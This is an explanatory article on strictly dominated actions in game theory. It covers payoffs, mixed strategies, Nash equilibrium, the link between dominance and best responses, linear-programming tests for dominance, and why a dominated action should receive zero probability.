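# Strictly dominated actions: when agents should avoid them, in games with and without common payoffs

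## Games, payoffs and choices by chance

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have used it since. An action is strictly dominated when a single alternative would leave the agent better off whatever everybody else does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, almost all theorists regard avoiding such actions as a minimum requirement of rationality.

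An *agent* (game theorists usually write "player") is anything that has preferences and chooses among alternatives, such as a person, a bee, a firm or a country. An *action* is one move available to an agent at a single decision point. The agents' actions together produce an outcome, and each agent's *payoff* is a number for how good that outcome is according to that agent's preferences, with higher numbers being better. A *game*, in the simplest sense, consists of a list of agents, the actions available to each, and the payoffs that result from every combination of actions.

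### What a payoff includes

On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or a ball marked "steal". Bonanno (2015) opens the main part of a game theory textbook with a round in which Sarah and Steven play for $100,000. If both split, they get half each. If one steals and the other splits, the stealer takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything.

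Whether Sarah should steal depends on her preferences as well as the money. Stealing never brings her less money than splitting and sometimes brings her more, but Bonanno objects that concluding she should steal assumes something about what she wants. If she cares only about her own winnings, she ranks taking everything first and the even split second, and is indifferent between the two outcomes that leave her with nothing. If she is fair-minded and also wishes Steven well, she might instead rank the even split first, taking everything second, Steven taking everything third, and neither of them getting anything last. Splitting is then the better choice whichever ball Steven picks. Bonanno calls the table of outcomes without preferences a "game-frame". Adding preferences turns it into a game, so the same rules and money can give different games.

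A payoff includes any concern the agent has for others, for fairness, or for keeping its word, so the definition doesn't assume that agents are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogota, who must each name a city to an aid agency. The agency gives the most if they name the same city, less if each names the other's, and the least if each names her own. Neither saint wants anything for herself, but they still face a prisoner's dilemma.

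### The Prisoner's Dilemma

That trap is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the usual telling, the police hold two suspects and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves two years on a minor charge. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten.

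Staying silent is *cooperating* (with the partner, that is, and not with the police), and confessing is *defecting*. Game theorists set out such a game in a *payoff matrix*, with one agent's actions as the rows and the other's as the columns. Each cell holds the row agent's payoff first and the column agent's second. With the numbers used from here on, the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
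|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs defines a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects.

An analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma applies to agents whose payoffs match the matrix above after their concern for others has been counted. Decent people might cooperate, but then the matrix may not describe their payoffs. Suppose the entries were sums of money, and each agent cared only about the combined total. The payoffs would then be 6 each if both cooperate, 5 each if exactly one does, and 2 each if neither does. Each agent would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma.

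### Choosing by chance

An agent can use a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing its action by chance with fixed probabilities. Taking one action for certain is the special case in which that action has probability 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which choosing by chance is useful. A fugitive has to cross a river by one of three bridges, and an armed pursuer is hidden at one of them. If the fugitive can find a reason to prefer one bridge, the pursuer can find the same reason and wait there. If the bridges are otherwise equally safe, the fugitive can avoid this by choosing each with probability one third. The fugitive then escapes two times in three, wherever the pursuer waits.

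To compare mixed strategies one needs the *expected payoff*, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and let Row cooperate with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. Both cooperate with probability *pq*, Row alone defects with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and so on round the matrix. Row's expected payoff is

3*pq* + 0·*p*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + 1·(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p*(1 + *q*).

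If each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, for instance, Row's expected payoff is 2.25. This calculation multiplies the two agents' probabilities, which is valid only if they choose independently. Some of the hardest disputes about dominated actions are about cases where they don't.

Averaging payoffs also requires their sizes to be meaningful, while ranking them requires only their order. For the greedy Sarah, it made no difference whether the even split counted as 3 or 3.9, as long as it stayed below the payoff for taking everything, but it does make a difference when chance is involved. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to give the sizes a meaning by using gambles. If the best outcome is set at 5 and the worst at 0, a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation means that the agent is indifferent between mutual cooperation for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and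 a 40% chance of the worst. A payoff of 1 for mutual defection means the same with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst.

The end points 0 and 5 were arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agent's preferences. So "3 each" does not mean that the two agents are equally happy, because the method measures each agent only against its own best and worst outcomes.

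### Best responses, equilibrium and Pareto optimality

A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other players do. In the formula above, Row's expected payoff falls as *p* rises, for every value of *q*. Row's best response is therefore to defect (*p* = 0), whatever Row believes about Column.

In most games, the best response depends on the agent's belief. A mixed strategy can also be a best response, but only if every action it gives some probability is a best response by itself. Otherwise the agent could raise its average payoff by moving probability from a worse action to a better one.

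A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others. This means no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. The most useful of Bonanno's interpretations here is the self-enforcing agreement. Suppose the agents agree beforehand on what each will do, but no court can enforce the agreement. When each expects the others to keep it, no agent has a reason to break it if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement to cooperate is not self-enforcing, because an agent who expects the other to keep it can get a payoff of 5 by breaking it. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

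The bridge game has no equilibrium in which both sides choose a bridge with certainty, because one of them would always want to switch. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Suppose that falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second bridge, and cobras kill one in five of those who cross the third. In equilibrium, the pursuer waits at the safe, rocky and cobra bridges with probabilities 49/121, 41/121 and 31/121. The fugitive then has a 72/121 chance of surviving, just under 60%, at every bridge. The fugitive chooses the bridges with probabilities 36/121, 40/121 and 45/121, so the most dangerous bridge is, perhaps surprisingly, the most likely choice.

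An equilibrium describes what each agent would do given the others' actions, not whether the outcome is good for the agents as a group. Adding up payoffs can't settle that, because different agents' payoffs have no common scale. Game theorists use a weaker test: an outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no other outcome makes some agent better off and none worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection fails this test because mutual cooperation gives both agents 3 instead of 1. The other three outcomes pass, but this doesn't guarantee that they are fair. In two of them, a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0, and any other outcome would give that defector less.

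### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Agents have *common payoffs* when every agent receives the same payoff in every outcome. A small example, known as Hi-lo, has two agents who each choose "high" or "low" without seeing the other's choice:

| | Column picks high | Column picks low |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks high | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents' interests don't conflict here, and they only need to match their choices. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* notes that common payoffs arise often in distributed computing, where the agents belong to one team and each agent's payoff is the organization's payoff. Such games always have a joint strategy that gives every agent at least as much as any other joint strategy would, and it is both Pareto optimal and a Nash equilibrium. In Hi-lo, that strategy is for both agents to pick high.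 Common payoffs don't guarantee that the agents find this outcome, because both picking low is also an equilibrium. An agent who expects the other to pick low gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by switching.

The fugitive and the pursuer are at the other extreme. Whatever helps one hurts the other by the same amount, which makes their game *zero-sum*. Most situations lie in between. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

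### Actions and plans

In all these examples each agent chooses once, without seeing what the other has done. Now let Row move first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and let Column see the move before replying. Column still has only two actions, cooperating and defecting, but there are more than two ways for Column to go about the game. A *plan* is a full rule saying which action an agent takes in every situation it may face, including in response to others. (Game theorists usually call this a strategy.) Column may face two situations, with two actions in each, and so has four plans:

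| Column's plan | If Row cooperates | If Row defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Always defect | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Copy Row | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Do the opposite of Row | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

Row's payoff is again listed first. A plan covers every situation that could arise, including those that never do. For example, if Column plans to copy Row's action, the plan includes a response to defection, even though Row may well cooperate.

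The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means starting at the last move and working backwards. If Row has cooperated, Column gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Row has defected, Column gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Column therefore defects in either case. Row foresees this and expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so Row defects too, just as when both players move at the same time.

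That reasoning considers each of Column's actions separately, at the moment Column chooses it. Suppose instead that Row knew for certain that Column would copy Row's action. Row would then get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row would cooperate and Column would also get 3. If Row knew that Column would always defect, Column would get only 1. But to follow the copying plan, Column has to cooperate when defecting would bring 5. An action can therefore be a poor choice at the time it is taken and still belong to a plan that benefits the agent, provided that others know of the plan and believe the agent will follow it.

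An agent can work out a best response if it knows what every other agent will do, but agents seldom know this. Which actions can an agent rule out without that knowledge, and should it always rule them out?

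## What it means for an action to be strictly dominated

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can rule out cooperating without knowing the other agent's choice, because defecting *strictly dominates* it. Switching to defecting gains the agent 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The smaller gain, 1, is the *margin* of the dominance.

Strict dominance compares the agent's payoffs within each column, where the other agent's action is fixed. In every column, defecting gives the agent a higher payoff than cooperating. Mutual cooperation (3) is better for the agent than mutual defection (1), but the agent can't choose between them because the other agent's action determines the column.

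Now take any finite game. Let *c* stand for a combination of the others' actions, one for each other agent, and let *u*(*a*, *c*) be the agent's payoff from action *a* when the others do *c*. For a mixed strategy *σ*, *u*(*σ*, *c*) is the expected payoff. Action *a* is strictly dominated when

there is a *σ* such that, for every *c*, *u*(*σ*, *c*) > *u*(*a*, *c*).

An action *a* is strictly dominated if one particular alternative gives the agent a higher payoff than *a* does, whatever the others do. The alternative may be a single action or a mixed strategy. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) first defines dominance by single actions only, then extends the definition to mixed strategies.

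The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. If it were reversed, the condition would be that for every *c* there is some alternative better than *a*, perhaps a different one each time. That would only show that an agent who could see *c* in advance would never take *a*. An agent who has to choose without seeing *c* needs a single alternative that is better than *a* for every *c*.

The definition of strict dominance covers the other players' mixed strategies, although it refers only to their definite actions. As Nachbar (2023) explains in *Game Theory Basics I*, the expected payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against each combination of the others' actions. An alternative that has a higher payoff against every combination therefore also has a higher expected payoff against any mixed strategy.

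### Dominance by a mixed strategy

Suppose an agent has three actions, U, M and D, and the other agent has two, Left and Right. Only the first agent's payoffs matter here:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 4 |

Neither U nor D dominates M on its own, because U gives a lower payoff than M against Right, and D gives a lower payoff than M against Left. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between U and D, its expected payoff is 1.5 against Left and 2 against Right. Both are higher than M's payoff of 1, so the coin toss strictly dominates M, by at least 0.5.

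The coin does not have to be fair. If the agent plays U with probability *p* and D otherwise, its expected payoff is 3*p* against Left and 4(1 − *p*) against Right. Both payoffs exceed 1 when *p* is between 1/3 and 3/4.

The payoffs already include the agent's attitude to risk, because their sizes come from its preferences among gambles. The coin toss therefore dominates M even though the agent gets 0 instead of 1 when the coin picks D and the other agent plays Left. Nachbar has an example in which changing the attitude to risk removes the dominance. Three actions have payoffs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), where the first number in each pair is the payoff against Left. A coin toss between the first two gives 5 on average in both columns, so it dominates the third. Now replace every number by its square root, which is one way to represent an agent who dislikes risk. The coin toss then gives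 about 1.6 on average and the third action gives 2, so the third action is no longer dominated, although the order of the payoffs is the same. Dominance by a single action depends only on the order of the payoffs within each column, while dominance by a mixed strategy also depends on their sizes.

### Losing in every column without being dominated

If M's payoff in the example with U, M and D rises from 1 to 2 in both columns, U still beats M against Left (3 to 2), and D still beats M against Right (4 to 2). An agent who knew the other's action would therefore never choose M. But no single alternative beats M in both columns. A mixed strategy that plays U with probability *p* and D otherwise would need *p* above 2/3 to beat M against Left and below 1/2 to beat M against Right, which is impossible.

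M is now a sensible choice for an agent who is unsure what the other player will do. If Left has probability 0.6, M has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1.8 for U and 1.6 for D.

An agent can avoid every dominated action and still play a dominated mixed strategy. In the same game, if the agent plays U with probability 4/7 and D with probability 3/7, it expects 12/7, about 1.71, in both columns. M gives 2 in both, so M strictly dominates this mixed strategy, even though neither U nor D is dominated.

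Apt gives a borderline case in which actions A, B and C have payoffs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) against the other agent's actions Left and Right. A coin toss between A and B has the same expected payoff as C against either action, so C is not strictly dominated. Apt calls C a "never best response", but at that point he considers only responses to a definite action by the other agent. An agent who thinks Left and Right are equally likely expects 1 from each of A, B and C, so C is a best response to that belief.

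### Weakly dominated, and worse on average

An action is *weakly dominated* when one particular alternative is never worse and is better in at least one case. In symbols, ≥ replaces > for every *c*, but > must still hold for at least one *c*.

For the greedy version of Sarah on *Golden Balls*, splitting is weakly dominated but not strictly dominated, because she gets nothing either way if Steven steals. Splitting is still a best response if she is certain he will steal. It can also be part of a Nash equilibrium, because if Sarah splits and an equally greedy Steven steals, neither can gain by switching alone. Nachbar calls weakly dominated choices imprudent, because they stop being best responses once the agent gives every combination of the others' actions some probability, however small.

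"Worse on average" is a different idea again, and it depends on the probabilities used. If Left and Right are equally likely, U has an expected payoff of 1.5 and D has 2, so U is worse on average. If Left has probability 0.9, U has 2.7 and D has 0.4, so D is worse. Neither action dominates the other. A strictly dominated action is worse on average for every set of probabilities, provided that the same probabilities apply to both actions. They do when the agents choose independently, but they may not when one agent's choice is evidence about another's.

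### Dominated actions and beliefs

An agent that maximises its expected payoff takes a best response to whatever it believes the others will do. We can therefore also rule out any action that is a best response to no belief. Dean (2017) shows in *Rationalizability* that this test is equivalent to strict dominance.

The two tests agree in every finite game, so an action is strictly dominated exactly when no belief makes it a best response. Game theorists usually credit this result to Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984). The statistician Abraham Wald had proved a similar result in the 1940s for a decision-maker who faces an unknown state of the world instead of other agents. Wald called a decision rule admissible if no other rule weakly dominates it, and showed that in finite problems every admissible rule is best for some assignment of probabilities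 to the states.

The easy half of the result is that a strictly dominated action *a* is not a best response to any belief. A belief is a set of weights on the columns, and an alternative that beats *a* in every column also beats it in every weighted average of the columns.

The other half is harder. It starts from an action that nothing dominates and has to produce a belief that justifies it. With two columns, a picture is enough:

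1. Draw each action as a point, with its payoff against Left on the horizontal axis and its payoff against Right on the vertical axis. U is at (3, 0), D is at (0, 4), and M, in the version with the higher payoffs, is at (2, 2). Mixed strategies fill in the triangle between the three points.
2. Any strategy that strictly dominated M would be a point both above M and to the right of it. Since nothing dominates M, the triangle has no points in that quadrant.
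3. The triangle and the quadrant are both convex, which means that each contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. M belongs to the triangle and sits at the corner of the quadrant, so the line has to pass through M.
4. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant. Its equation therefore has the form *qx* + (1 − *q*)*y* = *k*, with *q* between 0 and 1.
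5. Now read *q* as the probability of Left. The expression *qx* + (1 − *q*)*y* is then the expected payoff of the strategy at the point (*x*, *y*). Every point of the triangle lies on the line or below it, so no strategy has a higher expected payoff than M. M is a best response to the belief *q*.

In this example, any *q* from 1/2 to 2/3 gives a suitable line. When M is at (1, 1), there is no such line, because U or D always has a higher expected payoff than M's 1. U's expected payoff is 3*q* and D's is 4(1 − *q*). The larger of the two is lowest at *q* = 4/7, where both equal 12/7. With more columns, the picture has more dimensions and a plane replaces the line, but the argument stays the same.

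Weak dominance has a matching result, which Apt also credits to Pearce. In a finite game with two agents, an action is weakly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief that gives every action of the other agent a positive probability. Splitting is weakly dominated for greedy Sarah, since it is a best response only if she gives zero probability to Steven splitting.

The result also implies that in a finite game an agent always has an action that isn't strictly dominated, because every belief has at least one best response and a best response can't be strictly dominated. This can fail in infinite games. Apt describes one in which each agent names a natural number and receives that number as its payoff. Naming a number one higher is always better, so every action is strictly dominated. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the equivalence from finite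 games to games with compact sets of actions, such as all prices from 0 to 100, and *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) extends it to a much wider class of games with bounded payoffs.

### Three or more agents

With three or more agents, the result holds only if an agent's beliefs may treat the others' choices as correlated. Nachbar shows this with a game in which the first agent has three actions, here called L, M and R, and each of the two other agents chooses A or B. The first agent's payoffs are:

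| | Both choose A | They choose differently | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| M | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 8 | 8 |

No strategy strictly dominates L. A mixed strategy that plays M with probability *p* and R otherwise gives 8*p* if both others choose A and 8(1 − *p*) if both choose B. These payoffs add up to 8, so they can't both be more than 5, and giving some probability to L doesn't help.

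Yet L is not a best response to any belief on which the others choose independently. L can be a best response only if the two others are very likely to match. If they choose independently, the agent can be nearly sure that they will match only if it is nearly sure what each will choose. But if both will almost certainly choose A, M yields about 8 and L only about 5, and if both will almost certainly choose B, R yields about 8 and L again only about 5. If each of them tosses a fair coin, L has an expected payoff of 2.5, while M and R each have 6.

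Suppose instead that the agent thinks both will choose A or both will choose B, with probability 1/2 each. L then has an expected payoff of 5, while M and R have 4 each, so L is the best response to this correlated belief.

The proof shows why the result involves such beliefs. The separating line, or its counterpart in higher dimensions, gives a weight to each combination of the others' actions, and the proof does not require those weights to be the product of one probability for each agent.

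It seems reasonable to hold a correlated belief about people who can't coordinate. Bernheim and Pearce, who introduced the study of choices that some belief can justify, both required independent beliefs, according to Manea (2016) in *Strategy & Information*. But Manea points out that a correlated belief can express uncertainty about which of two theories is true. An agent may know that two strangers choose separately and still think that either both will pick A or both will pick B, perhaps because, as Nachbar suggests, they went through the same school system. Learning one stranger's choice would then give the agent evidence about the other's, even though neither affects the other. This also seems a good reason to accept that L is not a mistake. Requiring independent beliefs would mean rejecting some actions that no alternative dominates.

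### A test for dominance

Checking whether a single action dominates *a* is simple: compare the two payoffs in every column. There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so checking them one by one is impossible, but a *linear programme* can search them all at once. A linear programme maximises a quantity subject to constraints that contain only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Etessami, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, sets it up as follows. Let *x*(*b*) be the probability that the alternative gives to action *b*, and choose these probabilities and a number *y* so as to

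maximise *y*, subject to

- Σ *x*(*b*) *u*(*b*, *c*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *c*) + *y* for every combination *c*, where the sum runs over the agent's actions *b*
- Σ *x*(*b*) = 1
- *x*(*b*) ≥ 0 for every *b*.

The linear programme includes the number *y* because linear programmes can't handle strict inequalities. It measures how far the alternative is ahead of *a* in the column where that lead is smallest. Action *a* is strictly dominated exactly when the largest possible *y* is above 0.

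When M's payoffs are (1, 1), the constraints are 3*x*(U) + *x*(M) ≥ 1 + *y* and 4*x*(D) + *x*(M) ≥ 1 + *y*. The best solution gives U probability 4/7 and D probability 3/7, with a margin of 5/7, compared with 0.5 for the fair coin. When M's payoffs are (2, 2), the largest possible *y* is 0, reached by choosing M itself, so M is undominated.

Etessami also sets a puzzle with three columns and four actions, whose payoffs are (30, 0, 0), (0, 30, 0), (0, 0, 30) and (5, 5, 5). The fourth action is strictly dominated, although it looks like a reasonable compromise, because choosing each of the others with probability one third gives an expected payoff of 10 in every column. Mixing only two of them would not dominate it, because any two both give 0 in one of the columns.

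The solution to the programme is never strictly dominated itself, since a strategy that dominated it would have allowed a larger *y*. So when an action is strictly dominated, the test also gives the agent a better strategy without the same flaw. Multiplying all the agent's payoffs by ten multiplies the margin by ten, but it doesn't change which actions are dominated.

The margin of 5/7 is also the smallest amount, across all beliefs, by which M at (1, 1) falls short of the best response. This minimum occurs at *q* = 4/7, where the shortfall is 12/7 − 1 = 5/7. The two amounts match because of a version of the equivalence with margins, which *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) proves by exchanging the order of a maximum and a minimum. Imagine a zero-sum game in which the agent picks an alternative to M, an opponent picks the column, and the opponent pays the agent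 whatever the alternative gains over M. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if both may randomize, the most the agent can guarantee itself equals the least to which the opponent can hold it.

When the other agent's actions are definite, "for every column there is something better" is much weaker than "there is something better for every column". The two statements become equivalent when beliefs replace definite actions and mixed strategies are allowed, so the order of the quantifiers no longer matters.

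### Single actions in a longer game

This definition assumes that the agent chooses once. In a game with several moves, applying it to whole plans can give a different answer from applying it to each action. Suppose Column sees Row's move before replying in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The plan of copying Row is only weakly dominated by the plan of always defecting, because both give Column the same payoff if Row defects. But once Row has cooperated, copying means cooperating, which is strictly worse for Column than defecting. The plans tie only when Row defects, in which case Column never faces that choice.

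Some games also have hidden information. In poker, an agent knows its own cards but not its opponent's. Game theorists call a group of positions that an agent can't tell apart an *information set*. The agent has to act the same way throughout the set because it doesn't know which position it is in.

Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, looks for the right definition of a dominated action at an information set. Removing an action makes a game smaller, whereas finding a dominated plan often doesn't simplify the game, because undominated plans may use all the same actions.

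It would be too strict to use the natural definition that every possible final payoff after action *b* must be higher than every possible final payoff after action *a*. In one of Ganzfried's examples, an agent chooses without seeing the result of a fair coin toss. One action leads to −100 or +100, depending on the coin, and the other leads to −50 for certain. The first is better by 50 on average, and no other agent can change that, but this definition doesn't count the second as dominated because the first can lead to −100. Nor does it count cooperating in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma as dominated, since mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection.

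Another possible definition compares whole plans. Under it, *a* is strictly dominated if some plan that avoids *a* does better than every plan that takes it, whatever the other agents do. This definition fails for the same reason that copying Row is only weakly dominated. If another agent can end the game before the decision comes up, the plans give the same payoff in that case, so none is strictly better.

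Under Ganzfried's own definition, an action *a* at an information set is strictly dominated if switching from *a* to a single probability distribution over the other actions there always raises the agent's expected payoff, with everything else kept the same. This must hold, with the same distribution, for all plans for the agents that reach the information set with positive probability and have the agent choose *a* there.

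The other agents' plans include their replies to what the agent does. Cooperating in an early round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is not dominated in this sense, because the other agent may plan to reward it later.

"Everything else" also includes the agent's own later choices, even foolish ones. Suppose that *a* ends the game with a payoff of 0, while *b* leads to a second choice between 10 and −5. A sensible agent would take *b* and then 10. But *a* is not dominated under Ganzfried's definition, because an agent that planned to take −5 afterwards would do worse by switching to *b*. The definition is most convincing where the agent has no further decisions to make. At such points, in games where agents never forget what they knew, it agrees with the earlier definition in Richard Gibson's 2014 thesis, which used counterfactual values. These measure what an action is worth assuming the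 agent itself did everything it could to reach the decision.

These last decisions are also the ones that Ganzfried can test efficiently in games with two agents. An opponent who may hold any of 169 kinds of hand, and either calls or folds with each, has 2¹⁶⁹ plans, so a linear programme with a constraint for each plan would be too large to solve. Ganzfried instead describes the opponent's plans by the probabilities of sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the game. A standard result about linear programmes then replaces the huge list of constraints with a short one. The test requires the gain from switching to be at least some positive number, which serves as the margin, times the probability of reaching the decision, so plans that never reach it make no difference.

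Ganzfried tried the test on a simple form of two-player poker. The first player either bets everything or folds, and if the first player bets, the second either calls or folds. Each player starts with $1,600, and the forced opening bets are $100 and $200. One of the two actions is strictly dominated for 85 of the first player's 169 kinds of hand and, once those actions are removed, for 96 of the second player's. The first player still has to make a decision with 84 kinds of hand, and the second with 73. The stricter definition, which compares every possible final payoff, rules out no actions in this game. Even folding a pair of aces, the best starting hand, isn't ruled out, because folding loses only $100 while betting everything can lose $1,600.

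## Why a dominated action should get zero probability

An agent that finds a strictly dominated action among its options could drop it, or could merely take it less often. The argument for dropping it runs as follows:

1. The agent ranks its strategies by expected payoff.
2. Its own choice neither changes what the others do nor gives evidence about it.
3. Action *a* is strictly dominated, so there is one strategy *σ* with *u*(*σ*, *c*) > *u*(*a*, *c*) for every combination *c* of the others' actions.
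4. Take any strategy that gives *a* a probability *p* above zero. Let the agent play *σ* whenever it would have played *a*, and change nothing else. Its expected payoff against *c* rises by *p* × [*u*(*σ*, *c*) − *u*(*a*, *c*)].
5. This gain is positive for every *c*, so it is also positive on average, whatever the agent believes about *c*. The original strategy was therefore not the best one available.

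If *σ* sometimes plays *a*, the agent can remove *a* from *σ* and scale up the other probabilities, which makes the gain larger.

Independence fails for some agents, such as two copies of one program, and the argument doesn't cover them as it stands. The premise about expected payoff is the orthodox view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), though it has prominent critics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives the agent more whatever the other player does, so the comparison involves no averaging. The argument relies more on the premise when the better alternative is a mixed strategy, because the comparison then uses average payoffs. In the example where U gives 3 against Left and 0 against Right, D gives 0 and 4, and M gives 1 against both, a fair coin toss between U and D dominates M. An agent that judged every strategy by its worst possible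 payoff would still prefer M to the coin toss, because M guarantees 1 and the coin toss can end in 0.

### The cost of playing it rarely

The margin *m* is the smallest amount by which *σ* beats *a* in any column. Playing *a* with probability *p* therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff by at least *pm* compared with playing *σ* instead. The coin toss beats M by 0.5 against Left and by 1 against Right, so an agent that plays M with probability 0.1 loses 0.05 against Left, 0.1 against Right, and an amount in between if it is unsure which to expect. Compared with the mixture that has the largest margin (U with probability 4/7 and D with 3/7), the loss is about 0.07 in both columns.

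Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, gives a more practical example. Customers live evenly spread along a line from 0 to 4, two firms each pick a whole-number position, and every customer buys from the nearer firm. A firm gets 1.5 more units of the market at position 1 than at position 0 if its rival is at 0 or 1, and 0.5 more if the rival is anywhere else. By symmetry, position 3 beats position 4 by at least 0.5 units. A firm that picked one of the five positions at random would put probability 0.2 on each end. If it moved that probability from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 3, it would gain at least 0.2 units on average, or 5% of the whole market, wherever the rival was.

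Halving *p* halves the loss, but only *p* = 0 removes it. An ideal agent, which calculates without effort and makes no mistakes, has no reason to accept even a tiny loss for no benefit. For a real agent, the effort of working out that an action is dominated might outweigh *pm*, and then it could be sensible to skip the calculation.

Being unpredictable is no reason to keep the action either. Suppose the fugitive choosing among three equally safe bridges, one of them watched, could also try to swim across but would certainly drown. Swimming one time in ten would make the fugitive harder to predict, but if the pursuer waits at a bridge, it would cut the chance of survival from about 67% to 60%. Mixing among the bridges helps because each bridge is a right choice for some position of the pursuer, while swimming is wrong wherever the pursuer waits.

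### No belief or equilibrium supports it

No amount of uncertainty justifies a dominated action, because some alternative is better in every case. The agent's probabilities affect only how it averages the gains from switching to that alternative, and an average of positive gains is positive. Even an agent with no probabilities could see that the alternative is better.

The same reasoning keeps dominated actions out of every Nash equilibrium. If an equilibrium assigned probability *p* to *a*, the agent could gain at least *pm* by moving that probability to *σ* while the others stayed as they were, and in an equilibrium no agent can gain that way. *Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes that this holds even when *σ* is a mixed strategy. The chapter's example also shows that this can rule out an outcome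 both agents prefer to the equilibrium. One of the first agent's three actions gives it exactly 1 less than another in every column, so no equilibrium uses that action. But one outcome with that action gives the agents payoffs of 4 and 7, while the game's only equilibrium gives them 3 and 5.

The conclusion does not always hold for weakly dominated actions. Osborne considers two firms that sell the same product at the same unit cost and may charge any price, where the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Charging the unit cost always brings zero profit, while a somewhat higher price never brings less and sometimes brings more. Charging the unit cost is therefore weakly dominated, yet both firms do it in the Nash equilibrium.

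### Avoiding dominated actions is not enough

Putting zero probability on dominated actions is necessary for a best response but not sufficient, because a mixture of undominated actions can still be dominated. For example, U gives a payoff of 3 against Left and 0 against Right, D gives 0 against Left and 3 against Right, and M gives 2 against both. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between U and D has an expected payoff of 1.5 against either column, which is less than the 2 it would get from M.

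M does not dominate every mixture of U and D. Playing U with probability 0.9 and D with 0.1 gives expected payoffs of 2.7 and 0.3, while M gives only 2 against Left. But another mixture dominates this one. If the agent moves 0.1 from each of U and D to M, it plays U with probability 0.8 and M with 0.2, and its expected payoffs rise to 2.8 and 0.4. The same shift works whenever U and D both have some probability, because it replaces an average payoff of 1.5 with a sure 2. A strategy that gives at least *ε* to each of them therefore earns at least *ε* less in every column than it would after moving *ε* from each to M.

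No belief could justify such a mixture, because U is a best response only if the probability of Left is at least 2/3, and D only if it is at most 1/3. To rule out such mixtures, an agent has to test its whole mixed strategy for dominance. Cheng and Börgers (2023) prove in *Dominance and Optimality* that, in a general setting and under certain assumptions, every choice that passes such a test is optimal in some situation.

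An undominated action may still be the wrong choice. An agent that is 90% sure the other player will choose Right breaks no dominance rule by playing U, but its expected payoff is 0.3, compared with 2.7 from D.

### Mistakes and exploration

Real agents sometimes choose an action by mistake. The economist Reinhard Selten used such mistakes, called trembles, to define a stricter kind of equilibrium in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Each agent takes every action with at least some tiny probability, and a "perfect" equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of these trembling games as the trembles shrink to zero. Because trembles let play reach every part of the game, they expose foolish choices in a strategy for situations that would otherwise never arise.

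A slip that the agent can't prevent doesn't break the rule. It changes the decision problem, so that the agent chooses only what to aim at. If slips are equally likely whatever it aims at, it should never aim at a dominated action, and in Selten's trembling games it gives such an action the minimum probability. In the example where M has a payoff of 1, a 2% chance of playing M by accident lowers the agent's expected payoff by at least 0.01 compared with the coin toss, so the agent would be better off giving up any smaller amount to prevent the slip. An agent that could have prevented the slip without giving up anything has broken the rule.

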